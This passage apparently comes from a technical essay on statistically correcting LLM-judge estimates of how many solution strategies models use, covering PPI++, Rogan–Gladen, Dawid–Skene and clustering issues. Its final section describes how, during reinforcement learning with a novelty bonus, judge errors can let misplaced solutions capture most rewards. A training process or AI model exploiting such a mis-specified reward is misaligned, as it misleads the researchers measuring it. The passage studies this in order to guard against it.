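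This method requires no estimate of s or m, and it works however the judge is biased. A version called PPI++ gives a poor judge less weight, so the result relies more on the human labels. But the labelled pairs must be a random sample of the pairs in question, or the researcher must reweight them.

A balanced validation set breaks this assumption. If half of the labelled pairs differ and the judge's error rates are both 15%, the judge and the people will each label about 50% of the pairs "different". The correction is then zero, so the estimate stays at 22% although the true rate is 10%. Lee and colleagues' 80 pairs would therefore suit the Rogan–Gladen formula better, provided that the error rates carried over.

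Using earlier labels to choose which pairs to label next causes a similar problem. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) states that most methods of this kind assume a fixed sampling plan, and develops a method for rankings where the choice of comparisons depends on earlier results.

In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead. The estimate was 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, which narrowly excludes the true lead of 4.8.

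### Models of rater error

A third method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, treats the correct labels as unknown. It starts with a guess at them, such as the majority verdict, and estimates each rater's error rates from that guess. It then revises the labels, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Human labels can be treated as coming from one more rater, or as known answers for some of the pairs.

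The standard version assumes that each pair has a correct verdict and that, given that verdict, raters make errors independently. If three judges who are each right 90% of the time all call a pair "same", and half the pairs in the set use the same strategy, the method gives a probability of about 99.9% that the judges are right. That probability is far too high if the judges share errors, as Yang and colleagues' two AI coders probably did. The method also can't find the correct verdict for a pair that the definition leaves open.

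### Why clustering complicates the corrections

All three methods are easiest to apply to separate yes-or-no verdicts. When 16 solutions are clustered, misplacing one can change up to 15 of the 120 pairs, so treating the pairs as independent makes the result look far too precise.

Even a perfectly corrected share of "different" pairs would not determine the number of strategies. Sixteen solutions split 9 and 7 between two strategies have 63 different-strategy pairs, and so do sixteen solutions split 11, 2, 2 and 1 among four.

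Researchers can avoid both difficulties by applying prediction-powered inference to the counts. People regroup the judge's solutions for a random sample of problems, and researchers correct the judge's count by the average difference. For example, if the judge finds an average of 2.3 strategies per problem over 150 problems, and people find 0.3 fewer than the judge on a random 30 of them, the corrected count is 2.0. If the difference varies between problems with a standard deviation of 0.8, the correction has a margin of error of about 0.29, and reducing that to 0.15 would take about 110 problems. The human grouping still has to be a sensible standard, and researchers have to state how finely it separates strategies.

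### Requirements for four uses

A count that is good enough to describe a model may be useless as a reward. The table's middle column gives published advice or practice, and its last column gives requirements that follow from the calculations above.

| Use | Published | Derived from the calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Describing one model | Say whether the figure is corrected, and report the judge's error rates with intervals (Fiedler) | State the granularity, and have people confirm an example of each strategy named |
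| Ranking models | Measure error rates for each model and report their difference with an interval (Fiedler) | Require the gap to exceed the difference in bias plus sampling error |
| Stating an absolute count | Correct the bias and include the uncertainty of the human-labelled sample (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, for shares) | Correct with human counts on random problems, or show that both f and g are low |
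| Giving reward | Compare the in-loop judge with a held-out judge during training (Lee and colleagues) | Have people repeatedly check current rollouts, especially those with the largest bonuses |

The weakest descriptive claims need very little agreement. If people agree that two of a model's solutions to a problem use different strategies, that shows the model uses at least two strategies on the problem, whatever the judge's error rate.

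Rankings need more care when models are close. In Fiedler's maths test, the judge's error rates for the two models were not clearly different. Even so, a shared correction turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9, with an interval that excluded zero. A gap that fails the test is better reported as a tie.

For an absolute count, equal errors no longer cancel, so without a correction it isn't enough that f and g are similar across models.

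Reward is the most demanding use because the judge's error rate changes as the model learns. With a 1/n bonus, where n is the size of a solution's group, errors matter most among solutions that the judge places alone. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 correct solutions use rare strategies and are each rightly placed alone, and that the judge wrongly places 2% of the other 970 alone, which is about 19 solutions. Those 19 then receive 39% of the largest bonuses. If training cuts the rare solutions to 10 and raises the error rate to 6%, the share going to misplaced solutions rises to 86%, although the judge still places 94% of all solutions correctly.

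A validation set from before training would not show this change. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the in-loop and held-out judges changed places within the first few steps, so checks should begin that early and continue at regular intervals, because a passed check may no longer hold as the model changes. At each check, people could compare 50 of the solutions with the largest bonuses with the other rollouts for the same problems. A sample of 50 gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, enough to tell 39% from 86%. The researchers should decide beforehand what share of false novelty would make them suspend the bonus.
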